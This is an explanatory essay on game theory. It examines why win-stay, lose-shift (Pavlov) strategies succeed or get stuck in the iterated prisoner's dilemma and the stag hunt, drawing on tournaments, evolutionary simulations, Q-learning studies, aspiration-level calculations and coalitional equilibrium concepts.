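Computer tournaments test strategies against a much wider range of opponents. The largest contests in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) had thousands of entrants. Each strategy began with 100 copies, and every pair played 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A strategy's number of copies in the next generation was proportional to the points it earned, and no mutants arrived later. Strategies that relied on points from weak opponents therefore declined as those opponents disappeared.

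Among the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies, Pavlov, tit-for-tat and Grim all did well. Always defect had the highest score in a simple round-robin, but it didn't last once scores affected the next generation. In a larger field of 5,021 strategies, many of which used up to five past rounds, Pavlov was not among the ten best. Grim came sixth and tit-for-tat seventh. The winner combined the two, playing tit-for-tat until the opponent defected twice in a row and then defecting forever.

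The strategy in third place was a modified Pavlov. It cooperates in the first two rounds and then follows Pavlov, but its players also defect whenever the opponent has defected in both of the last two rounds. Against a constant defector, they lose only the first two rounds, while ordinary Pavlov players keep cooperating every other round. The change has a drawback that couldn't appear in these contests, because their players never make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Ben both use the modified rule and Ann defects by accident. Both defect in the next round, as they would under Pavlov. Ann is then ready to cooperate, but Ben has seen two defections in a row and defects again. From then on, they take turns trying to cooperate, but never do so in the same round until another mistake occurs.

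So the rankings are good evidence that Pavlov is too easy on defectors, but little evidence of how valuable its error correction is. Grim's high rank also suggests the second point, since two Grim players would stop cooperating after the first accident.

A different tournament, the 2005 iterated game theory tournament, is often cited as evidence for Pavlov. It consisted of four separate competitions, and according to *Collective Strategies With a Master-Slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an adapted version of Pavlov called APavlov, or Adaptive Pavlov, won the fourth. *The Pavlov Strategy*, a forum post, is therefore only partly right in reporting that it won the tournament. The 2017 text of *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also makes the broader claim, listing Adaptive Pavlov among previous tournament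 winners without saying which competition it won.

Adaptive Pavlov also uses a set of rules to identify what kind of opponent it is facing, which ordinary Pavlov players can't do. In *How to design a strategy to win an IPD tournament*, its designer, Jiawei Li, separates the tasks of estimating the likely opponents, playing optimally against each and escaping from mutual defection. The victory therefore doesn't show how strict Pavlov would have done. One of the other competitions added random errors, which ought to suit Pavlov. Excluding teams of programs that sacrificed their own scores to help a partner, the best entrant there was the Derived Belief Strategy, which isn't a version of Pavlov.

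### Longer memory and the choice of strategies

Entrants choose the strategies in a tournament, but in most evolutionary models the researcher does. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that this can distort the results. One of their examples is a model with always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, which includes a strategy that responds to the opponent's last move but leaves out most of the other ways of responding to it. When they added the missing strategies, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. They recommend starting with every strategy of a given complexity and using the simulation to find which ones matter.

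By this standard, the model with all 16 memory-one strategies is better evidence for Pavlov than the model with four, even though Pavlov's share in it is smaller. Including every strategy with a longer memory is much harder. There are 2^(4ⁿ) deterministic strategies based on the last n rounds, which gives 16 for one round, 65,536 for two, and about 18 quintillion for three. In *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) say this growth is why mathematical results beyond one round are so difficult to obtain. Their own results concern symmetries in how strategies change over time and do not show which strategy wins.

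Recent simulations suggest that Pavlov does less well when players can remember more. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) presents a framework for any length of memory and any network of contacts, and finds that long-memory strategies promote cooperation more effectively than short-memory ones. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) simulated a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an error rate of 2 percent. Strategies with a two-round memory made up 61 percent of the population in the long run, and players cooperated on about 81 percent of moves. Cooperation collapsed when the error rate rose above about 15 percent.

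These percentages are for a class of strategies, so they don't identify a successor to Pavlov. Li and colleagues tested only three of the 65,536 two-round strategies for their ability to take over a population of defectors. The payoffs they used are also unfavorable to strict Pavlov, which can barely hold off defectors in that game even without mistakes. A game with a larger reward for mutual cooperation would be a fairer test of whether the second round of memory makes the difference.

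If any strategy is allowed, no strategy prevails permanently. García and van Veelen show that a population can leave any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma through an "indirect invasion", in which a mutant that earns exactly as much as the residents spreads by chance, and then another strategy exploits the mutant. In a game without mistakes, unconditional cooperators could spread this way among Pavlov players, since everyone would cooperate, and defectors could then exploit the cooperators. Mistakes block this particular route because they let Pavlov players exploit the cooperators.

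Imhof and colleagues cite a result more favorable to Pavlov. In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that in games with errors, under their definition of stability, Pavlov is evolutionarily stable among strategies of finite complexity and tit-for-tat is not. This is compatible with García and van Veelen's finding because the two results rest on different assumptions about errors and about which strategies can appear. In their simulations, García and van Veelen found repeated movement between cooperation and defection, and they conclude that how new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the players are.

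### Learning within a lifetime

Players can also change their strategies by trial and error during play, without being replaced. The result again depends on which strategies they can learn. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies learners who respond only to the other player's last move, and so can't learn Pavlov. It gives conditions under which a population of these learners moves toward tit-for-tat or constant defection. In one example, agents who all learned at the same speed were certain to end up defecting, while a population with varied learning speeds moved toward tit-for-tat.

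Studies of whether learners arrive at Pavlov mostly use Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. With a one-round memory, the learner keeps eight estimates, one for each move after each of the four possible outcomes. Each is an estimate of the total future payoff from making that move, with later payoffs discounted. After every round, the learner adjusts the estimate for the move just made toward the payoff received plus the discounted value of the best next move. The learning rate determines the size of the adjustment. The learner usually picks the move with the higher estimate but occasionally explores by choosing at random, which affects the game in the same way as a mistake.

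At any moment, the table therefore amounts to one of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. A strategy used by both learners is stable if the estimates it produces favor the moves it already prescribes. Always defect, Grim and Pavlov can be stable, but the other 13, including tit-for-tat, cannot. Of the three, only Pavlov keeps cooperation going, because an exploratory defection ends cooperation between Grim players.

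Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, used a close relative of Q-learning to study how often learners reach Pavlov. One of their games had payoffs T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. When players had perfect information and switched at once to the best reply, at most one starting point in 64 led to Pavlov. They then let the players learn gradually, but still from average payoffs, so that luck played no part after the start. Up to 40 or 50 percent of starting points then led to Pavlov, provided that the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

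Finally, they let the players learn from the payoffs they actually received, in batches of a few thousand rounds. The share that reached Pavlov rose to over 80 percent. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations in what the players experience can move them away from any of the three strategies, but less easily from Pavlov. Learning in batches took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and learning after every round took about a million.

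*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov. The proof uses self-play, meaning that both players share one table of estimates. They begin by defecting, but some of the initial estimates are optimistic, including the one for cooperating after mutual defection. In the simplest case, without exploration, learning then proceeds in three stages.

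1. Both players defect round after round, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks toward what it really brings. The untested estimate for cooperating stays where it was. Eventually it is the higher of the two, and both players switch to cooperation.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls until cooperating looks better there too.
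3. They cooperate after both outcomes and defect after the other two, which makes them Pavlov players. Mutual cooperation pays as well as they had hoped, so they stay.

With exploration, the same thing happens with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. In this case, though, the theorem guarantees only that the players reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy of the second stage. In experiments with 100 runs per setting, no pair learned to cooperate when the exploration rate was 0.2. Players that used a small neural network instead of the table also learned Pavlov.

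Self-play makes cooperation much easier to learn. Because the players share a table, they always revise their strategies together, so neither gets the sucker's payoff for trying cooperation first. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis. Barfuss and Meylahn still found a great deal of cooperation with separate learners, but they showed this in simulations and did not prove it.

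Much of this work comes from economists who worry about pricing software. If two competing sellers let learning algorithms set their prices, cooperation between the algorithms means that customers pay more. Sellers in changing markets would probably let their algorithms keep exploring, so the algorithms would never settle permanently on a strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore ask how much of the time the algorithms cooperate.

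Their answer compares what a single deviation costs. For a Pavlov player who defects during mutual cooperation, the cost is δ(R − P) − (T − R), where δ is the discount factor. A player who cooperates during constant mutual defection loses P − S. The smaller this cost, the closer together the estimates for the two moves are, and the more easily chance can reverse their order. When exploration is rare, Meylahn and Schäfer's condition for Pavlov to be more stable than constant defection becomes

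δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

This condition is stricter than the one for Pavlov to be an equilibrium. In the donation game with b = 4c, the equilibrium condition requires δ above one third, and this one requires δ above two thirds. For very patient learners, it reduces to T − S < 2(R − P), which is also the condition for Pavlov to be risk dominant against always defect. In the donation game, this becomes b > 3c, the threshold that Imhof and colleagues found for evolving populations without tit-for-tat. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not meet the condition however patient the learners are, while the payoffs Barfuss and Meylahn used meet it easily.

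The condition is a rule of thumb, since it leaves out the size of the fluctuations, but it predicts well. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, running each ten times for 200 million rounds. The full condition, which includes the effect of exploration, scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same prediction scores at most 0.5. They tested discount factors only up to 0.85, because more patient learners took too long to show a stable pattern. They also prove that, with a small enough learning rate, the learners repeatedly return to every pair of strategies that are each a best reply to some strategy. Constant defection is one such strategy, so even where cooperation dominates, the players occasionally lose it and have to relearn it.

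## Why does win-stay, lose-shift settle for a worse outcome?

Pavlov players leave mutual defection because its payoff, P, disappoints them. Players who are satisfied with P follow the rule (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperating only after mutual cooperation, so a single mistake can leave them defecting for a very long time.

Suppose Ann and Ben both have an aspiration level of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Ann defects by accident while they are cooperating. From the next round on, both defect. If one of them later cooperates by accident, that player gets 0 and goes back to defecting. They return to cooperation only if both make a mistake in the same round. If each player errs one percent of the time, this happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and the cooperation that follows lasts about fifty rounds.

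If Ann and Ben instead aspire to 4, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average 2. They earn close to 3 only with the aspiration levels that produce Pavlov.

The stag hunt is a good game for studying what win-stay, lose-shift itself contributes to a poor result, because it lacks the temptation to defect that also works against cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that players in a stag hunt can sustain mutual cooperation simply by always cooperating. The difficulty is in reaching mutual cooperation in the first place.

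### The stag hunt at three aspiration levels

The payoffs below come from *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011). They are the same as in the stag hunt described earlier, except that a hare hunter gets 2 instead of 3 if the other player hunts stag.

| A player's own move | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 3 |

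Both players hunting stag is still an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Hunting stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does.

If stag counts as C and hare as D, the same calculation that produced Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma gives three different rules.

| Aspiration level | Payoffs that count as wins | Four numbers | What the player does |
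|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 2 | 4, 3, 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | hunts stag only after both hunted stag |
| above 2, up to 3 | 4, 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | copies the other's last move |
| above 3, up to 4 | 4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | hunts hare only after hunting stag alone |

Pavlov is not among them. The middle rule is tit-for-tat, although its players look only at their own payoffs. A payoff of 4 or 3 means both players made the same move, so a player who repeats that move copies the other. A payoff of 2 or 0 means they made different moves, so a player who shifts also copies the other. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes tit-for-tat in any two-move game where both payoffs for matching moves reach the aspiration level and both payoffs for different moves fall below it. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where the highest payoff goes to a player who defects on a cooperator.

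As before, each player makes the unintended move with probability ε. The players look back only one round, so the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the present one, which makes the sequence of outcomes a Markov chain. In the long run, play must enter each outcome as often as it leaves it, and this condition determines how often each outcome occurs.

**Aspiration level 2.** Let x be the share of rounds in which both players hunt stag. After such a round they both intend to hunt stag again, and they both do so with probability (1 − ε)². After any other round they both intend to hunt hare, so they hunt stag together only if both slip, which has probability ε². Therefore

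x = x(1 − ε)² + (1 − x)ε², which gives x = ε/2.

With an error rate ε of 1 percent, the two players hunt stag together in half a percent of rounds, make different moves in about 2 percent, and hunt hare together in the rest. Each earns about 3 − 3.5ε per round, or 2.965.

**Aspiration level 3.** These players repeat either equilibrium until one of them slips, which happens with probability of about 2ε per round. After a slip, one hunts stag and the other hare. Both are disappointed and both shift, so they exchange moves and are disappointed again. They continue exchanging moves until another slip, which is equally likely to bring them together on stag or on hare. Write s, h and m for the shares of rounds with both on stag, both on hare and different moves. For small ε,

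2εs = εm and 2εh = εm, so s = h = m/2.

The players spend a quarter of the time at each equilibrium and half the time mismatched, so their average payoff is (4 + 3 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Two tit-for-tat players divide their time the same way in the prisoner's dilemma.

**Aspiration level 4.** Hunting hare together now disappoints both players, so they shift together and are hunting stag in the next round. But they have the same trouble with mismatches as players who aspire to 3. Both shift, and they exchange moves until someone slips. The slip leads to stag either immediately or after one round of hare, so the players leave a mismatch for stag as often as they leave stag for a mismatch:

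2εs = 2εm, so s = m = 1/2.

In a mismatched round, one player gets 2 and the other gets 0, an average of 1. Over time, each player averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 per round.

Players who aspire to 2 earn more than those who aspire to 3 or 4, although they almost never hunt stag together. Aspiring to 4 gets the players out of the worse equilibrium, but whenever they choose different actions, they both switch at the same time, so their actions still differ in the next round.

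### Players who sometimes repeat a losing move

The players can stop failing to coordinate if they don't always shift after a loss. In Napel's (2002) bargaining model, dissatisfied players abandon their last move with some positive probability instead of with certainty. Suppose a losing player in the stag hunt shifts with probability q, where q is between 0 and 1, and a winning player still always stays.

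When both players in a mismatch are disappointed, there is a probability q(1 − q) that only the stag hunter shifts, and both end up hunting hare. There is the same probability that only the hare hunter shifts, and both end up hunting stag. Otherwise they both shift or both stay, and remain mismatched. The players no longer have to wait for another mistake to end the mismatch, which lasts 1/(2q(1 − q)) rounds on average, or two rounds if q is one half.

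If the players aspire to a payoff of 3, they spend half the time at each equilibrium, because they leave stag and hare equally often and each mismatch is equally likely to lead to either. Their average payoff rises from 2.25 to 3.5.

The improvement is greater for players who aspire to 4. Hunting stag together is the only outcome that satisfies both of them, so they keep moving until they reach it. With q = 1/2, they take four rounds on average to return to stag after a slip, counting the round of the slip. With one percent errors, they hunt stag together in about 93 percent of rounds and each earn about 3.82 per round on average. As errors become rarer, their average payoff approaches 4.

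Hesitation does little to help players who aspire to 2. In a mismatch, the hare hunter is satisfied with 2 and stays, so the stag hunter has to switch to hare, and hesitating only delays the switch. When q is one half, the players hunt stag together about 1.5ε of the time, which is still close to zero.

Game theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if it still occurs a positive share of the time as the error rate shrinks to zero. When losing players hesitate, only hare is stochastically stable if players aspire to a payoff of 2, both equilibria are stable if they aspire to 3, and only stag is stable if they aspire to 4.

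The next table compares the average payoffs in the two games when mistakes are very rare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are the same whether losing players always shift or shift half the time.

| Aspiration level | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, losers always shift | Stag hunt, losers shift half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

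No fixed level produces the best joint outcome in both games. Players need a level above 3 to switch away from hare, but at that level they also abandon mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If they were equally likely to face either game and hesitated after losses, a level of 3 would give them the highest average payoff, 3.25.

Posch simulated a harder version of this problem, in which players face a randomly selected game, and reported that win-stay, lose-shift was very successful. This doesn't contradict the table, because some of those players averaged their payoffs over several rounds or adjusted their aspiration levels. The result suggests that a rule can do well across many games while falling short of the best outcome in some of them.

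### Suboptimal success

The averages in the stag hunt arise because win-stay, lose-shift divides payoffs into wins and losses but doesn't rank the wins. Players who aspire to 3 behave the same way after a payoff of 3 as after a payoff of 4, so they leave either equilibrium only by mistake, and at the same rate. They would spend no more time hunting stag together if it paid 400 instead of 4.

An outcome is a suboptimal success if it meets every player's aspiration level but another outcome would be better for all of them. Hunting hare together is a suboptimal success for players who aspire to 3 or less. So is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma for players who aspire to 1 or less. Players who make no mistakes and never revise their aspirations can't leave such an outcome once they are in it, because nobody has a loss to react to. This holds for any number of players and moves.

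These players keep hunting hare because the payoff meets their aspiration, not because hunting hare is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for players who aspire to 4, yet they leave it at once. Pavlov players stay in mutual cooperation even though it is not an equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends on what a player could get by changing alone, and players following win-stay, lose-shift never make that comparison. The equilibrium does matter when a player tries something else, because a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 and doesn't learn that hunting stag together would pay 4.

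Mistakes can take the players out of a suboptimal success, but how easily depends on the aspiration level. At a level of 3, a single mistake disappoints both players and gives them a chance of reaching stag. If each player makes a mistake in one percent of rounds, one happens about every fifty rounds. At a level of 2, a single mistake disappoints only the player who made it, and that player goes back to hare. To escape, both players have to make a mistake in the same round, or one has to make a mistake while the other is still hesitating.

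Even the chance of reaching stag after one slip can be smaller than it first appears. In Chasparis and colleagues' model, a dissatisfied player experiments with a probability proportional to the size of the disappointment. Suppose two players aspire to 3 and have a 10 percent chance of shifting for each point they fall short. In a mismatch, the stag hunter is 3 points short and has a 30 percent chance of shifting, while the hare hunter is 1 point short and has a 10 percent chance. Only the stag hunter shifts in 27 percent of such rounds, and only the hare hunter in 7 percent. The players therefore end up on hare almost four times as often as on stag, and in the long run they hunt stag together only about a fifth of the time. Reacting more strongly to a worse result works against them in this game because the player who makes the more promising move gets the worse result.

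#### If only one player wants more

Suppose Ann aspires to 4 and Ben to 2, both always shift after a loss, and both start with hare. Ben is satisfied and stays with hare. Ann shifts to stag, gets 0, shifts back to hare, gets 3 and tries stag again. She averages 1.5, while Ben's payoff alternates between 2 and 3, averaging 2.5.

If Ben slips and hunts stag in a round when Ann does, both get 4 and keep hunting stag until one of them slips. They enter this outcome with probability about ε/2 per round and leave it with probability about 2ε, so they hunt stag together a fifth of the time. Ann's long-run average is 2 and Ben's is 2.8, whereas both would earn 3 if Ann were satisfied with hare. Her higher aspiration keeps her returning to stag, but Ben is satisfied with hare and joins her only by mistake.

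#### Why the order of the payoffs matters

Many authors, including Hübner and colleagues, use stag hunts in which a hare hunter gets more when the other player hunts stag than when both hunt hare. Swapping the 2 and the 3 in the payoff table gives such a game, in which a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare.

An aspiration level of 3 now produces Pavlov. Hunting hare together disappoints both players, so they shift to stag and stay there. After a slip, they recover as they would in the prisoner's dilemma, by hunting hare together for one round and then returning to stag. They don't need to hesitate for their average payoff to approach 4. They would get stuck on hare only if their aspiration level were 2 or less.

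In the stag hunt described earlier, where a hare hunter always gets 3, every aspiration level above 0 and up to 3 gives the rule (1, 0, 0, 0). The range that gives tit-for-tat disappears, because hunting hare has the same payoff alone or together. So "win-stay, lose-shift in the stag hunt" can mean Pavlov, tit-for-tat or a version of Grim, depending on the aspiration level and the payoff for hunting hare alone. But in all of these games, the players keep hunting hare together only if the payoff for doing so reaches their aspiration level.

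### When strategies evolve in stag hunts

We might expect evolution to remove aspiration levels that keep players on hare. Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, studied this for the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies with small errors. They took populations of 1,000 players all using one strategy, replaced 1 percent of them with players using another, and let players imitate those who earned more. They repeated each invasion 100 times and followed the chains of successful invasions until they reached populations that no other strategy could invade. They covered the whole range of symmetric two-move games, with R set to 1 and P to 0.

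In prisoner's dilemmas with a moderate temptation to defect, all chains ended with Pavlov. In stag hunts, they could end with any of several strategies, depending on the starting population and the order of the invasions. Unconditional cooperation was generally the most common end state. As the payoff for cooperating alone fell, Pavlov became less common and (1, 0, 0, 0) more common. When this payoff was very low and the temptation to defect was almost as large as the reward for mutual cooperation, (1, 0, 0, 0) was more common than unconditional cooperation.

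The payoffs in the worked example explain how populations of stag hunters and hare hunters can both last. A contented hunter is a player with the numbers (1, 0, 0, 0). When one plays against someone who always hunts stag, they both hunt stag a third of the time and are mismatched the other two thirds. This happens because a slip by either player switches the contented hunter to hare, but only the contented hunter's own slip switches it back to stag.

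| | Against a contented hunter | Against someone who always hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| A contented hunter earns | 3 | 2.67 |
| A player who always hunts stag earns | 1.33 | 4 |

Each strategy does better than an invader when nearly everyone uses it. Players who always hunt stag have the advantage only if they make up more than five ninths of the population. In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator yields a lower payoff than cooperating with one, so unconditional cooperation can last once it is established.

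Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also classify win-stay, lose-shift players by which payoffs satisfy them. Ambitious players are satisfied only with the highest payoff, balanced players with either of the two highest, and modest players with anything but the lowest. Contented hunters are modest. The researchers found that ambitious rules were not evolutionarily stable in any of the games. They attribute this to the rules' need for others to exploit. Once the exploited players have gone, the ambitious ones do badly against each other.

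That explanation suits the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt, where players earn the highest payoff by hunting stag together, without exploiting anyone. In the worked example, ambitious players have an aspiration level of 4, and mismatched choices lower their payoffs. If they always shift after a loss, they average 2.5 with each other. A newcomer who always hunts stag earns close to 4 against them, because the ambitious player returns to stag within two rounds of any slip. Players who don't react to their payoffs therefore replace the ambitious ones.

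In some stag hunts, another end state was the strategy (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players using it alternate between the better equilibrium and the worse one. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues see this as support for Posch and colleagues' finding that win-stay, lose-shift is inefficient in some games. However, no single aspiration level produces (0, 0, 0, 1) in a stag hunt.

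They conclude that modest ambitions are a good rule of thumb for social dilemmas. For the stag hunt, this is true only if success means resisting invasion. A population of hunters who each settle for a payoff of 3 when 4 is available can be very hard to displace.

#### Randomness and larger populations

Later simulations give a more favorable picture of what evolution can achieve, though not of deterministic win-stay, lose-shift. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), players could use memory-one strategies with any probabilities between nearly 0 and nearly 1. They compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others and tended to copy those who had earned more. Mutations introduced new strategies. Each probability in a new strategy had a one-in-three chance of taking its lowest value and a one-in-three chance of taking its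 highest. Otherwise, it could fall anywhere in between.

With 100 players and one mutation per 10,000 updates, populations reached the maximum payoff in many stag hunts but not all. With 1,000 players and one mutation per 100 updates, they reached it in every stag hunt that Nowak tried. But when he allowed only the 16 strategies with entries near 0 or 1, populations with the same size and mutation rate reached it in only some. Allowing the 65,536 strategies of this kind with a two-round memory made the maximum payoff reachable in all of them again.

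The calculations for hesitant players suggest one reason why intermediate probabilities help. Suppose everyone in the worked example is a contented hunter earning about 3, and a few mutants appear who aspire to 3 and shift half the time after a loss. The mutants also earn about 3 against contented hunters, since mistakes rarely lead such a pair to hunt stag. But they earn 3.5 with each other, so a small group of them can spread if mistakes are rare enough. Once the mutants are common, players who always hunt stag earn about 4 against them and can spread in turn.

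Mutants who always shift after a loss can't begin this process. They earn only 2.25 with each other if they aspire to 3, and 2.5 if they aspire to 4, which is less than the contented hunters already get. Hesitation therefore allows a half-way stage, in which a population stuck on hare can improve without first needing a majority of stag hunters. This is only one possible route, and Nowak's larger populations and higher mutation rates may have opened others.

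#### Learners who care about the joint payoff

Evolution is too slow to be much help to two players who are hunting hare now, but they might do better if they judged their results by what both of them earn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, using learners who repeatedly consider small random changes to their memory-one strategies. Selfish learners accept a change if it raises their own payoff. "Fairness-mediated team learners" accept a change if it raises the players' total payoff or brings their payoffs closer together, and they put more weight on the total when the payoffs are nearly equal.

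In stag hunts, pairs with at least one team learner were less likely than two selfish learners to settle at an inefficient equilibrium, and they earned more on average. But they could still get stuck, even when both players were team learners. McAvoy and colleagues attribute this to fair but inefficient equilibria where neither player can raise the total alone. In the worked example, two players who always hunt hare earn a total of 6. If one switches to stag, the total falls to 2, and it rises to 8 only if the other switches too.

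## Why does the better outcome need several players to change at once?

Suppose five hunters play a larger stag hunt. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag gets 4 if all five hunt stag and 0 otherwise. If everyone hunts hare, the group earns 15. As players switch to stag one after another, the total falls to 12, 9, 6 and 3, and only the fifth switch raises it, to 20.

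Hunting hare together is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who changes alone does worse. If the players follow win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 3, a player who hunts stag by mistake gets 0, counts that as a loss and returns to hare. The others still get 3, so they keep hunting hare.

### What a player learns by trying stag alone

A longer memory doesn't solve this problem. A player who kept an average payoff for each move would record 3 for hare and 0 for stag, and every further trial would seem to confirm it. The 0 is accurate while the others hunt hare, but it doesn't show what stag would yield if everyone hunted it. In Robbins's problem with two coins, occasional trials eventually reveal the better coin because a coin's bias doesn't depend on what anyone else does. In the stag hunt, players who experiment rarely and independently almost always try stag while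 the others are hunting hare.

Economists often interpret the random errors in their models as experiments. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, objects that a player who experiments alone always loses in the short run. To explain why anyone would do so, modellers have to give the players some foresight, such as a suspicion that something better exists, but players with a backward-looking rule have no foresight.

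### How long chance takes

As in the two-player hunt, satisfied players start hunting stag together only if they all slip in the same round. For n players this happens with probability εⁿ, so the average wait is 1/εⁿ rounds.

Once everyone is hunting stag, a single slip ends it, because the others then get 0 and shift to hare. The share of rounds in which all n players hunt stag is therefore about εⁿ⁻¹/n, compared with ε/2 for two players.

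The table shows the results for an error rate of one percent.

| Players | Average wait until all hunt stag | How long this lasts on average | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 rounds | 50 rounds | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 million rounds | 34 rounds | 1 in 30,000 |
| 5 | 10 billion rounds | 20 rounds | 1 in 490 million |

At one round per second, two players would wait just under three hours and five players about 317 years.

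More frequent errors shorten the wait, but at an error rate of 10 percent, five players would still wait 100,000 rounds and then hunt stag together for only two or three. Failed trials during the wait would reduce their average payoff from 3 to about 2.7.

Hesitating after a loss helps a little, because a player who keeps hunting stag for a few rounds gives the others more time to make the same mistake. If losing players shift only half the time, the wait falls to about 3,300 rounds for two players and 320 million for five. But a satisfied player still leaves hare only by mistake, so the wait still grows in proportion to 1/εⁿ.

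The wait depends mainly on the size of the smallest group that can gain by changing together. If any three of the five hunters could catch the stag, three simultaneous slips would be enough. There are ten ways to choose the three, so this would happen about once in 100,000 rounds.

### Equilibria that survive joint changes

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a stricter condition, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing moves together while everyone else keeps the same move. Hunting stag together is a strong equilibrium because nobody can get more than 4, but hunting hare together is not, because all five hunters would gain by switching to stag at once.

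Newton also describes a version that considers only groups of up to k players. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. When five hunters all hunt hare, no group of four or fewer can do better by changing together, so the outcome meets the condition for every k up to 4 and fails only at k = 5.

Avrachenkov and Singh (2015) point out in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* that the one-round prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Both players gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation, but either can then gain by defecting alone. The repeated game can have a strong equilibrium. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, Aumann (1960) describes his earlier work as relating payoffs in a single game to strong equilibria of the repeated one. Two sufficiently patient Grim players who make no mistakes are in a strong equilibrium,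 because neither gains by defecting and no joint plan gives both of them more than 3 a round.

Strong equilibrium can be too strict for agreements that players have to keep voluntarily. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that an outcome can fail the test because of a joint change that the players making it wouldn't all stick to. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a test for players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing joint changes. A joint change is self-enforcing if no smaller group among those who made it would gain from a further self-enforcing change.

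Newton describes other researchers' example of players who reach an agreement in a room and then leave one by one. Whatever order they leave in, those still in the room never want to make a different agreement.

| Outcome of a single round | Nash | Coalition-proof | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, all hunt hare | yes | no | no |
| Stag hunt, all hunt stag | yes | yes | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | yes | yes | no |
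| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | no | no | no |

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. A hunter who broke an agreement to hunt stag would get 3 instead of 4, so the hunters only have to switch together. Players in the prisoner's dilemma also need a reason to keep cooperating.

Avrachenkov and Singh turn the strong test into a model of behavior. In each period, a randomly selected group of players change their moves together if every member gains. The groups occasionally make mistakes. In symmetric coordination games with two players and two moves, the players always end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the long run. But groups in this model can recognize a beneficial joint change before making it, which players following win-stay, lose-shift can't do.

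In standard models with independent errors, two players who would each lose by changing alone change together with a probability of order ε², even if the joint change would benefit both. As errors become rarer, such a change becomes far less likely than a harmful mistake by one player. Newton considers this unrealistic where people sometimes meet and make plans. He proposes treating beneficial joint changes as more likely than harmful individual mistakes, and in two-player games his method then ranks equilibria first by efficiency and then by risk.

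### Players who calculate

Players who know the payoffs can get stuck at the same outcome. A best-response player picks the move that would have given the highest payoff against the others' last moves. The lecture slides *Learning* (Yildiz, 2024) use a game in which two players get 2 each if they both choose A, 1 each if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. After both choose B, each repeats it, because A would give 0 against B. After choosing differently, they swap moves every round, indefinitely. Players who use win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 1 make the same moves after each of the four possible pairs of choices.

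In the five-player stag hunt, hunting stag is the best response only if all four other players hunted stag in the previous round. Otherwise, a best-response player who is hunting hare has no more reason to switch than a player who is satisfied with hare.

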